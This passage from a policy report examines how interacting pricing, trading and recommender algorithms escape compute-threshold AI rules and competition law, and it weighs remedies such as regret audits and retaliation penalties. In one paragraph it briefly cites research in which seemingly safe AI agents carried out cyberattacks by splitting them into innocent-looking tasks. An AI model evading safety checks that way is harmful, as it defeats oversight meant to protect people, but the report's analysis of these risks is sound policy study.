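They would prefer a broad definition, but conclude that the Act requires a significantly greater risk from the most advanced models. On that reading, high prices might not count as a systemic risk even if a frontier model sets them. Fish and colleagues' agents earned less with GPT-5.2 than with the older GPT-4. If stronger models don't make high prices more likely, the risk of high prices is not specific to those models' capabilities, however much buyers lose.

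Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act's definition conflicts with decades of research in finance, which locates systemic risk in the connections between institutions. They also point out a "moving target problem", in which an older model may no longer count as among the most advanced once developers release better ones, even though neither the model nor its use has changed. They would separate the question of which risks are systemic from that of which developers should have extra duties. A compute threshold can be a sensible way to assign those duties, for example to spare small firms, without implying that smaller models are safe.

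Borrowing the definition of systemic risk from finance wouldn't help the shops' customers much. The term usually means that a whole system might break down, and a market where everyone pays 20% too much still works. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) starts from interactions between agents, but still uses "systemic" for events with extensive consequences, even if they are unlikely. Persistent overcharging may be quite likely but cost each buyer very little.

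California's definition leaves even less room, because SB 53 counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage from a single incident.

### Where the gaps apply

The three gaps don't apply equally to all the harms covered so far. In this table, "yes" means that the gap exists:

| | Size gap | Unit gap | Definition gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Yes for fixed rules and simple learners | Yes | Yes, though a crash is at least a single event |
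| Feeds | Not for the largest platforms, whose recommenders are big models | Partly, because one company runs the recommender but users and creators also adapt | Yes under the AI Act, but much less under the Digital Services Act |
| Pricing | Yes, except for agents that run on frontier models | Yes for mutual learners, but not for a shared vendor | Yes |
| Auctions | Yes for simple learners | Yes for mutual learners, but not for an agency that bids for rivals | Yes |

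Feeds are the clearest exception. Puri cites a 2019 estimate that recommenders were already among the largest workloads in the world's data centres. The AI Act's threshold leaves them out because they are not general-purpose models, but the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks, including those to elections and public debate. Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, partly because it isn't limited to the most advanced technology.

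All three gaps apply to mutual learners that set prices. The field evidence of harm from these learners is also among the weakest, and it comes mainly from the German petrol stations. The best-documented cases of harm, such as rental software and advertising agencies, often involve a company that an investigator can identify.

### What thresholds were meant to do

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that leaving out the shops' pricing programs is a sign that the thresholds work, since nobody designed them to catch such software. In Heim and Koessler's account, a regulator first chooses which risks to counter, then identifies the models that could pose them, and only then picks a metric and a number. If the risk is a large-scale disaster caused by a general-purpose model, a pricing program is out of scope regardless of its compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains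 that the aim is to single out a few potentially dangerous systems without regulating the great majority of AI models.

This answers the size gap well, but the unit gap less well, because interactions between agents can also cause the disasters that thresholds are meant to help prevent. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz mention research in which agents that had seemed safe could carry out cyberattacks by dividing them into innocent-looking tasks. Even a regulator who cares only about catastrophes therefore has reason to test models in groups.

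### Whether other laws are enough

The gaps matter less if other laws cover the same harms. Heim and Koessler argue that many requirements should depend on how people use an AI system, and that tort and criminal law should apply regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The RealPage case supports their argument, since the US Justice Department didn't need an AI law to sue the company.

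The other laws offer much less protection against programs that learn from each other's behavior. Two programs that reach a price of €6 by trial and error have made no agreement that competition law could punish. Existing law therefore works best when there is a shared vendor or an explicit deal to investigate. It is weakest in the same cases where testing a single program finds nothing.

### Smaller losses and the cost of more rules

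These harms are also less severe than the catastrophes that frontier AI laws target. The extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated comes to about $1.26 billion a year. A $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion a year if its annual probability is 1 in 1,000, and $10 billion if it is 1 in 100. The probabilities are illustrative, and the dollar figures leave out possible deaths.

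Hacker and colleagues identify four dimensions of systemic risk, which are scale, collective harm, complexity and irreversibility. Overcharging can be large in scale and hard to trace, but a company can lower its prices and often repay its customers. That is a good reason to reserve the strictest duties for possible catastrophes, but not to ignore a steady loss that an inexpensive rule could prevent.

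A rule's cost depends on how many harmless programs it covers. Suppose a million shops use learning software, and one in a hundred ends up in a pair like the one in the earlier table. Buyers would lose about €7.3 million a year across the 5,000 pairs. Requiring every shop to file a report that costs €100 a year would cost €100 million annually, almost 14 times the loss. If each pair instead cost buyers €28,000 a week, the annual loss would be €7.3 billion, and the reports could be worth the money if they brought prices down.

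Chiodo and Müller concede that registering every algorithm is "totally infeasible" and suggest starting with large, high-risk systems. They calculate that dealing with 70% of systems would cover 91% of interactions, because only 0.3² = 9% of pairs would consist of two remaining systems. The calculation gives every possible pair equal weight and holds only if controlling one program in a pair is enough. A program that is merely registered can still settle on €6 with its rival.

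*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* finds thresholds based on a model's observed effects promising but hard to put into practice. It also warns against thresholds based only on developer size, since small companies can build influential models.

The cost of compliance is a strong argument against a very low compute threshold or a universal register. It is a much weaker argument against rules that apply only to large markets, or to cases where prices have already risen without an obvious explanation.

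## Rules triggered by conduct, reach or market, 2010 to 2026

Many existing rules apply to a program regardless of its compute or abilities. They may depend instead on how fast a share price is moving, how many people use a platform, or whether rivals have agreed on prices. These rules can cover a pricing table with a few thousand entries as easily as a frontier model, so they have no size gap. Most still leave the unit gap open, especially for sellers whose programs learn from each other without their owners being in contact.

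### Trading halts and tests of trading programs

A circuit breaker halts trading after a sharp price move. One caused the five-second pause that ended the E-mini's fall on 6 May 2010, but US exchanges had no common circuit-breaker rule for individual shares. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Mistaken trades triggered the first pause by briefly doubling the price of the Washington Post Company's shares.

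In 2013 the exchanges began to replace these pauses with price bands. For most of the day, a large company's shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. So a $40 share can no longer drop straight to a penny, as some did in the flash crash.

Pauses can also hinder the traders who would correct a price. On 24 August 2015, US markets had nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they can't do so while trading in either is paused, and some funds' prices fell far below that value.

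A market-wide trading halt may speed up a fall if investors rush to sell before it begins. China introduced a rule requiring such halts in January 2016. The rule stopped trading on two of its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators then suspended the rule. The American version, which requires a larger fall to trigger, halted trading on four days in March 2020 and is still in force.

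These rules apply regardless of why a price moved, so they cover learning programs as well as programs that follow fixed instructions. But they respond only to large, sudden moves. The speculators in Dou and colleagues' simulations harmed the market by making prices move less than they should have, which would not trigger a circuit breaker.

Other rules cover the trading firms. Since 2011 US brokers have had to put controls on the orders they send to exchanges. Knight Capital still lost $460 million in 2012, and the SEC later fined the firm $12 million over the incident. EU rules that took effect in 2018 go further, requiring firms to test their trading algorithms before using them, limit the orders the algorithms can place, and be able to cancel all of those orders at once. These duties apply to any program, however simple, that decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order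 with little or no human involvement.

Tests like these are good for finding a fault in one firm's system. They are less useful against an event like the flash crash, when the fast traders' programs apparently behaved much as they had the day before.

### Platforms with 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, uses a threshold based on users rather than computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year their operators must assess the risks their services pose, including those from recommender systems and those to elections, public health and children. They must also reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit, and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual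 revenue.

The whole service is a better unit for studying a feedback loop than the recommender alone, because it includes users and creators. But the company does the first assessment itself, and measuring these risks is hard even for independent researchers. A platform could honestly report that a three-month experiment changed nobody's attitudes and still miss how ranking had changed what creators make. The Act partly addresses this by giving approved researchers access to platforms' data.

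The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, fining X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. It could establish all three without measuring how the feed affects people. In February 2026 it addressed a feed more directly, with a preliminary finding that TikTok's design, including its recommender, was addictive. The dispute over data access may matter more for feedback loops, since outsiders can't study them without the data.

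Amazon's marketplace is also large enough for these duties to apply. The Act's list of risks includes effects on consumer protection but doesn't mention high prices, so it is unclear whether Amazon would have to assess the combined effects of its sellers' repricing tools.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Besides its rules for general-purpose models, the EU AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Regardless of how much compute was used for training, a company that supplies AI for one of these uses must manage the system's risks, keep records, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate enough.

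The list covers price-setting only for life and health insurance, so the rules don't apply to software that sets the price of petrol, hotel rooms or apartments. It also excludes most feeds. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommenders of the largest social networks, but the final law left them out. The list does include AI intended to influence how people vote, but ordinary feeds aren't intended for that.

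The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. There is no evidence yet of how well these duties work. Even in health insurance, the duties apply to one system at a time, so two insurers could both comply while their programs learned to overcharge each other's customers.

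### Why US competition law needs an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, dates from 1890 and applies to software without amendment. It prohibits contracts and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. The agreement can be unspoken, but it must exist, so firms that merely watch and match each other's prices don't break this law.

A case about Las Vegas hotels tested how far this applies when rivals use the same software. *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, the court's opinion on FindLaw, describes GuestRev, a program that recommends room prices at least daily. Its vendor, Cendyn, allegedly advertised that hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations. Guests sued the hotels and Cendyn, saying that prices had risen as a result.

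In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case. The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves to use GuestRev, which the hotels had adopted over about a decade, starting in 2004. Their remaining claim rested on the separate contracts between Cendyn and each hotel. The court held that these contracts left each hotel free to set its own prices, with the same incentive as before to compete for its rivals' customers.

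The judges compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. All the hotels might then charge for a later checkout, but they would still be competing. The comparison works well for information about customers, but less well for a program that recommends a higher price because it has learned that rivals will follow, since the hotel then risks less by raising its price.

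The US antitrust agencies had taken a broader view. They argued that it can be enough for a vendor to propose joint action and for rivals to sign up, without any direct agreement between the rivals (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing*, 2025). The Justice Department made the same argument to the Ninth Circuit. The Supreme Court declined to hear the guests' appeal in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

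The Ninth Circuit said its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential information with others, and it didn't decide whether a firm may hand over binding control of its prices.

Alleged data sharing led another appeals court, the Third Circuit, to revive a case about Atlantic City hotels, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, in July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up*, 2026). The customers had alleged that the hotels gave current, nonpublic prices and occupancy figures to a common platform, knew that their rivals did the same, and very often followed the platform's recommendations. A Justice Department official pointed out that the decision only let a civil case proceed. In a criminal case, the government would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

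Both decisions make it harder to use Section 1 against mutual learners. Two shops that each run their own Q-learning program have no common vendor and exchange no private data. If separate decisions to license the same program don't amount to an agreement, separate decisions to use different programs are unlikely to. The agencies' broader theory wouldn't cover the two shops either, because nobody proposed anything to them.

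### What RealPage and the landlords accepted

In the RealPage case, by contrast, the government could point to pooled records and one company that controlled the software. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that the Justice Department published the settlement terms in November 2025 and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026.

Under the settlement, RealPage's software can no longer use rivals' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old, but the models can't estimate effects for any area smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned users' rents, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

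These terms should make it much harder for a landlord's software to react to a neighbour's confidential rents, but they are less certain to bring rents down. Year-old records from many landlords may still show how tenants respond when rents rise everywhere at once, although the limit on local estimates should make this information less useful. The department's list of terms also doesn't specify whether the software must use the elasticity for a single building or the lower one for buildings that raise their rents together.

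RealPage can still use publicly available rents. If the settlement works as intended, each landlord's copy of the software will rely mainly on that landlord's own records and rivals' advertised rents. The simulated sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study had much the same information. The landlords' programs wouldn't necessarily learn to keep rents high, but if they did, a court would no longer have an exchange of private data to object to.

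Starting in late 2022, renters brought their own cases against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that the court approved settlements of nearly $360 million in October 2026. That is less than four months of extra rent by Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate. The estimate and the settlements don't cover exactly the same renters or years, but a landlord who believed these figures would find the practice profitable even after paying the settlement.

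A Tennessee judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and Washington, D.C., can still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. They can't claim damages for residents, because the private settlements already cover those damages.

### State laws on shared pricing software

Two states changed their competition laws in October 2025. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to any "common pricing algorithm", which it defines as a method, used by two or more persons, that relies on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term. The definition covers public as well as confidential data and includes methods that don't learn, so a spreadsheet could qualify.

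Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 325* (2025), it is illegal to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce someone else to adopt the price it recommends. Using the algorithm isn't illegal in itself. Brown and MacKay use "coercion" to describe a fast seller whose price-matching leaves its rival no better choice than a high price. The law's ban on coercion would probably not apply to that seller, because it doesn't recommend a price to anyone.

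AB 325's change in procedure may have more effect. A plaintiff under California's competition law now only has to describe facts that make an agreement plausible, and doesn't have to rule out that the firms acted independently. More cases should therefore get far enough for plaintiffs to demand internal documents, though plaintiffs still have to prove the agreement to win.

Before AB 325 took effect, California's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight sent companies a letter about the law, *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025). But AB 325 wouldn't apply if two California petrol stations bought separate programs and those programs learned not to undercut each other. According to the legislature's analysis, quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, businesses with their own proprietary pricing tools "remain unaffected".

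New York's law is stricter but covers only rented homes. It bans software that performs a "coordinating function" for landlords. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7882* (2025), that function must include collecting rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more owners or managers. The law treats landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice of such software as having made an unlawful agreement, as Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) explains, so a prosecutor doesn't need to find an actual agreement.

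RealPage challenged the law as a restriction on speech. A federal judge found the company "marginally" likely to succeed and temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it, Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports. The block covers part of the law, and by late October 2026 the state had asked the judge to reconsider and RealPage had objected, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. Neither state's law has been in force long enough to show an effect on prices.

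The laws differ widely in whether they reach learning programs whose owners share no software, data or plans:

| Rule | Trigger | Does it reach learners that share nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers and price bands | A sharp price move | Yes, if they cause one |
| EU tests for trading programs | Automated trading | Yes, one firm at a time |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Only on very large platforms |
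| EU AI Act's high-risk list | A listed use | Yes, but for prices only in life and health insurance |
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | An agreement | No |
| California's AB 325 | A shared algorithm, plus an agreement or coercion | No |
| New York's rental law | Software that collects data from several landlords | No |

### Auditing a seller for regret

Researchers have proposed several ways to cover the programs that these laws miss. Jason Hartline and colleagues suggested in 2024 that regulators audit a seller's data instead of looking for an agreement. Their test measures regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by pricing differently. Regret should be low for a seller that competes and higher for one that keeps its price high alongside a rival, because that seller gives up the extra profit from undercutting.

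Suppose a regulator audits one of the two shops from the earlier example. The rival has charged €6 throughout. The audited shop's program has charged €6 in 90% of periods and tried €4 in the other 10%, chosen at random.

1. The shop hands over a log of its prices, its sales, and the probability with which the program chose each price.
2. The auditor works out average sales at each price, here 6 units at €6 and 10 units at €4. The program chose the low-price periods at random, so they are a fair guide to what €4 would have earned in the others.
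3. The auditor subtracts the shop's costs. With no costs, the shop earned €36 a period at €6 and €40 at €4.
4. The difference is the regret. In every period at €6, the shop gave up €4.
5. The shop fails if the regret is larger than an allowance for chance and for honest mistakes.

Like the test for swap regret in auctions, Hartline and colleagues' test evaluates each price the program charged separately. The auditor doesn't need the program's code, the rival's cooperation or any proof of punishment, so the test works equally well for Q-learning, a language model or a person. It also covers high prices that arise from coupling. Because the log comes from the real market, the audit measures how the program behaves with its actual rival, which a laboratory test of one program can't do.

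The shop's costs are the weakest point. If the shop claims that each unit costs it €1, its calculated profit is €30 at either price and its regret disappears. Hartline and colleagues acknowledged in later work that a seller can pass by pretending to have higher costs. They suggested that regulators accept only costs that are reasonable for the industry, which requires regulators to know the industry well.

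False alarms are another problem. Suppose profit swings by about €20 from one period to the next for unrelated reasons. After 4,000 periods, 400 of them at €4, the auditor's estimate of the regret would typically be off by about €1. If the allowance were also €1, up to one honest shop in six could fail. An allowance of €2 would cut this to about 3% and still catch nearly every shop with a regret of €4. Collecting data for 4,000 periods would take about five and a half months for a shop that changes its price hourly, and 77 years for one that changes it weekly.

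A shop that always charges €6 has no record of what it would have earned at €4, so an audit would require sellers to experiment with prices and keep proper logs. AB 325 does not require them to do either, and few firms would volunteer for an audit they might fail.

Some high prices would also pass an audit based on the weekly record. Suppose the slow shop charges €4.29 because it knows a fast rival will answer with €4.07. Both prices are above the competitive €4, but the audit would find no regret because each shop is earning as much as it can given how the other behaves. The audit would find regret if a fast shop instantly matched a price of €6, since that shop could earn €4.50 more by undercutting.

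Regulators could use a cheaper statistical screen to decide whom to audit. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) notes that regulators of wholesale electricity markets already check bids and prices for warning signs, such as prices that bunch together. But if one shop in a hundred is part of a high-price pair, and a screen catches 90% of those shops and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 85% of the flagged shops will not be part of such a pair. That error rate is tolerable for choosing whom to audit but not for imposing fines.

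### A learning rule that discourages retaliation

An audit finds high prices after buyers have paid them. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, instead change how the program learns. Their method, CURB, subtracts a penalty from the program's reward whenever its behaviour depends on whether the rival has just undercut it:

adjusted reward = profit − λ × D

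λ sets the strength of the penalty. D measures how differently the program chooses its price after a cut by the rival and after no cut. To calculate it, take the difference in probability for each price, ignore the signs, add them up and halve the total.

Suppose a shop's program charges €6 with a probability of 95% if its rival stayed at €6, but only 10% if the rival cut its price to €4. It charges €4 the rest of the time. The probability of each price changes by 85 percentage points between the two cases, so D is 0.85. With λ at €10, the program loses €8.50 of its reward. It would lose nothing if the probabilities were the same in both cases.

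Sivachandran and Paleja proved that, with two players and a strong enough penalty, the program can't settle into an equilibrium that relies on threats of punishment. In simulations, CURB substantially reduced collusion among Q-learners that set prices or quantities. It also reduced collusion among neural-network learners that set prices.

The proof depends on detecting price cuts very accurately. It guarantees that D is at least (1 − δ) × Δ / R in any working scheme of threats, where δ is the discount factor, Δ is the loss from a punishment just severe enough to deter a cut, and R is the range of possible profits. For the two shops, the discount factor is 0.9, a cut gains €4 and profits range from €24 to €40, so D is at least 0.1 × 4 / 16 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The guarantee holds only if the program misjudges whether its rival has cut its price in less than half that share of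 cases, or 1.25%. Real threats may produce a much larger difference than this minimum.

A larger difficulty is that CURB targets retaliation, which high prices don't always depend on. Citing Calvano and colleagues, Sivachandran and Paleja assume that threats sustain Q-learners' high prices, and they call this a modelling assumption. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's audit casts doubt on it, and coupled programs don't punish at all. CURB wouldn't penalise two programs that charged €6 whatever happened. It has a second component that nudges programs towards the competitive price, but the proof doesn't cover that component.

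The penalty can also discourage ordinary competition. A shop earns the most by charging €4.50 when its rival charges €6, and €4 when its rival charges €4. A program that always chose the most profitable price would have a D of 1, the highest possible, because D does not depend on how far the price moves. When it matched a cheaper rival, it would lose €10 of its reward.

Owners have little reason to install CURB, because they earn less if it works. A regulator could require it, but would then have to inspect the code of every pricing program, which an audit of sales data avoids.

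### Marketplaces that reward price cuts

A marketplace such as Amazon can change what sellers earn without changing their software. Justin Johnson and colleagues have proposed that marketplaces show sellers more prominently when they cut their prices. Suppose two shops compete, and the more prominent one takes 4 units of weekly sales from the other. The first shop to cut its price keeps the prominent position while its price stays low. If both shops charge €6, each earns €36 a week. A shop that cuts to €4 earns €56 that week. If its rival then also drops to €4, the first shop still sells 12 units and earns €48, which is more than the €36 it earned before, so the threat of retaliation no longer makes the cut unprofitable.

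This covers learning algorithms that share nothing, and the marketplace already has all the data it needs, but it may not want lower prices. With a 10% commission, it collects €7.20 a week from the two shops when they charge €6, but only €6.40 when they charge €4. Petrol stations on the same road don't sell through a marketplace, so this approach would not cover them.

Idowu and colleagues describe a related experiment by Chica and co-authors, in which Q-learning platforms paid a penalty whenever they charged more than the market average. Stronger penalties reduced collusion, and a large one almost eliminated it. Platforms that all charge the same high price would owe nothing under this rule, so it probably works by penalizing the first platform to raise its price. The rule might do less in a market where prices are already high. It would also penalize a seller that charges more because its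 product is better or costs more to make.

Changing what rivals know about one another can also help. In a container shipping case, the European Commission made companies stop announcing non-binding plans for future prices, which had let them signal increases. A partial restriction can backfire, as in the Australian petrol case, where margins rose when only one retailer lost its fast access to rivals' prices. Auction feedback made Q-learners compete in first-price auctions, but it could also backfire if the programs have memory.

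### Registers and identifiers for agents

Much of the evidence on pricing programs is weak because researchers had to infer which German petrol stations and US apartment buildings used them. A register of the pricing software each firm uses in one concentrated market, with the vendor and adoption date, would cheaply remove that guesswork. It would also show immediately when most sellers in a town rely on the same vendor.

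A more ambitious measure is to give each agent an identifier, so that a marketplace could trace a series of trades to one agent and restrict or ban it. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing standards and tools that other controls depend on, though their report is about agents built on language models.

Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can escape such identifiers by copying an agent, changing it slightly and releasing it under a new name, and that nobody has settled how large a change makes it a different agent. They also warn that it may be impossible to say which part of a system, or which episode of its training, produced the collusion. Holding the firm responsible for whatever its software does would avoid both problems, but many people would consider it unfair to punish a firm for a result it did not plan and could not have foreseen.

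A shop that evades a ban on its Q-learning program by training a new one loses whatever the old program had learned about its rival, which should disrupt the high prices for a while. A copy with the old table intact would keep the high price, so a ban would have to cover the learned values as well as the program's name.
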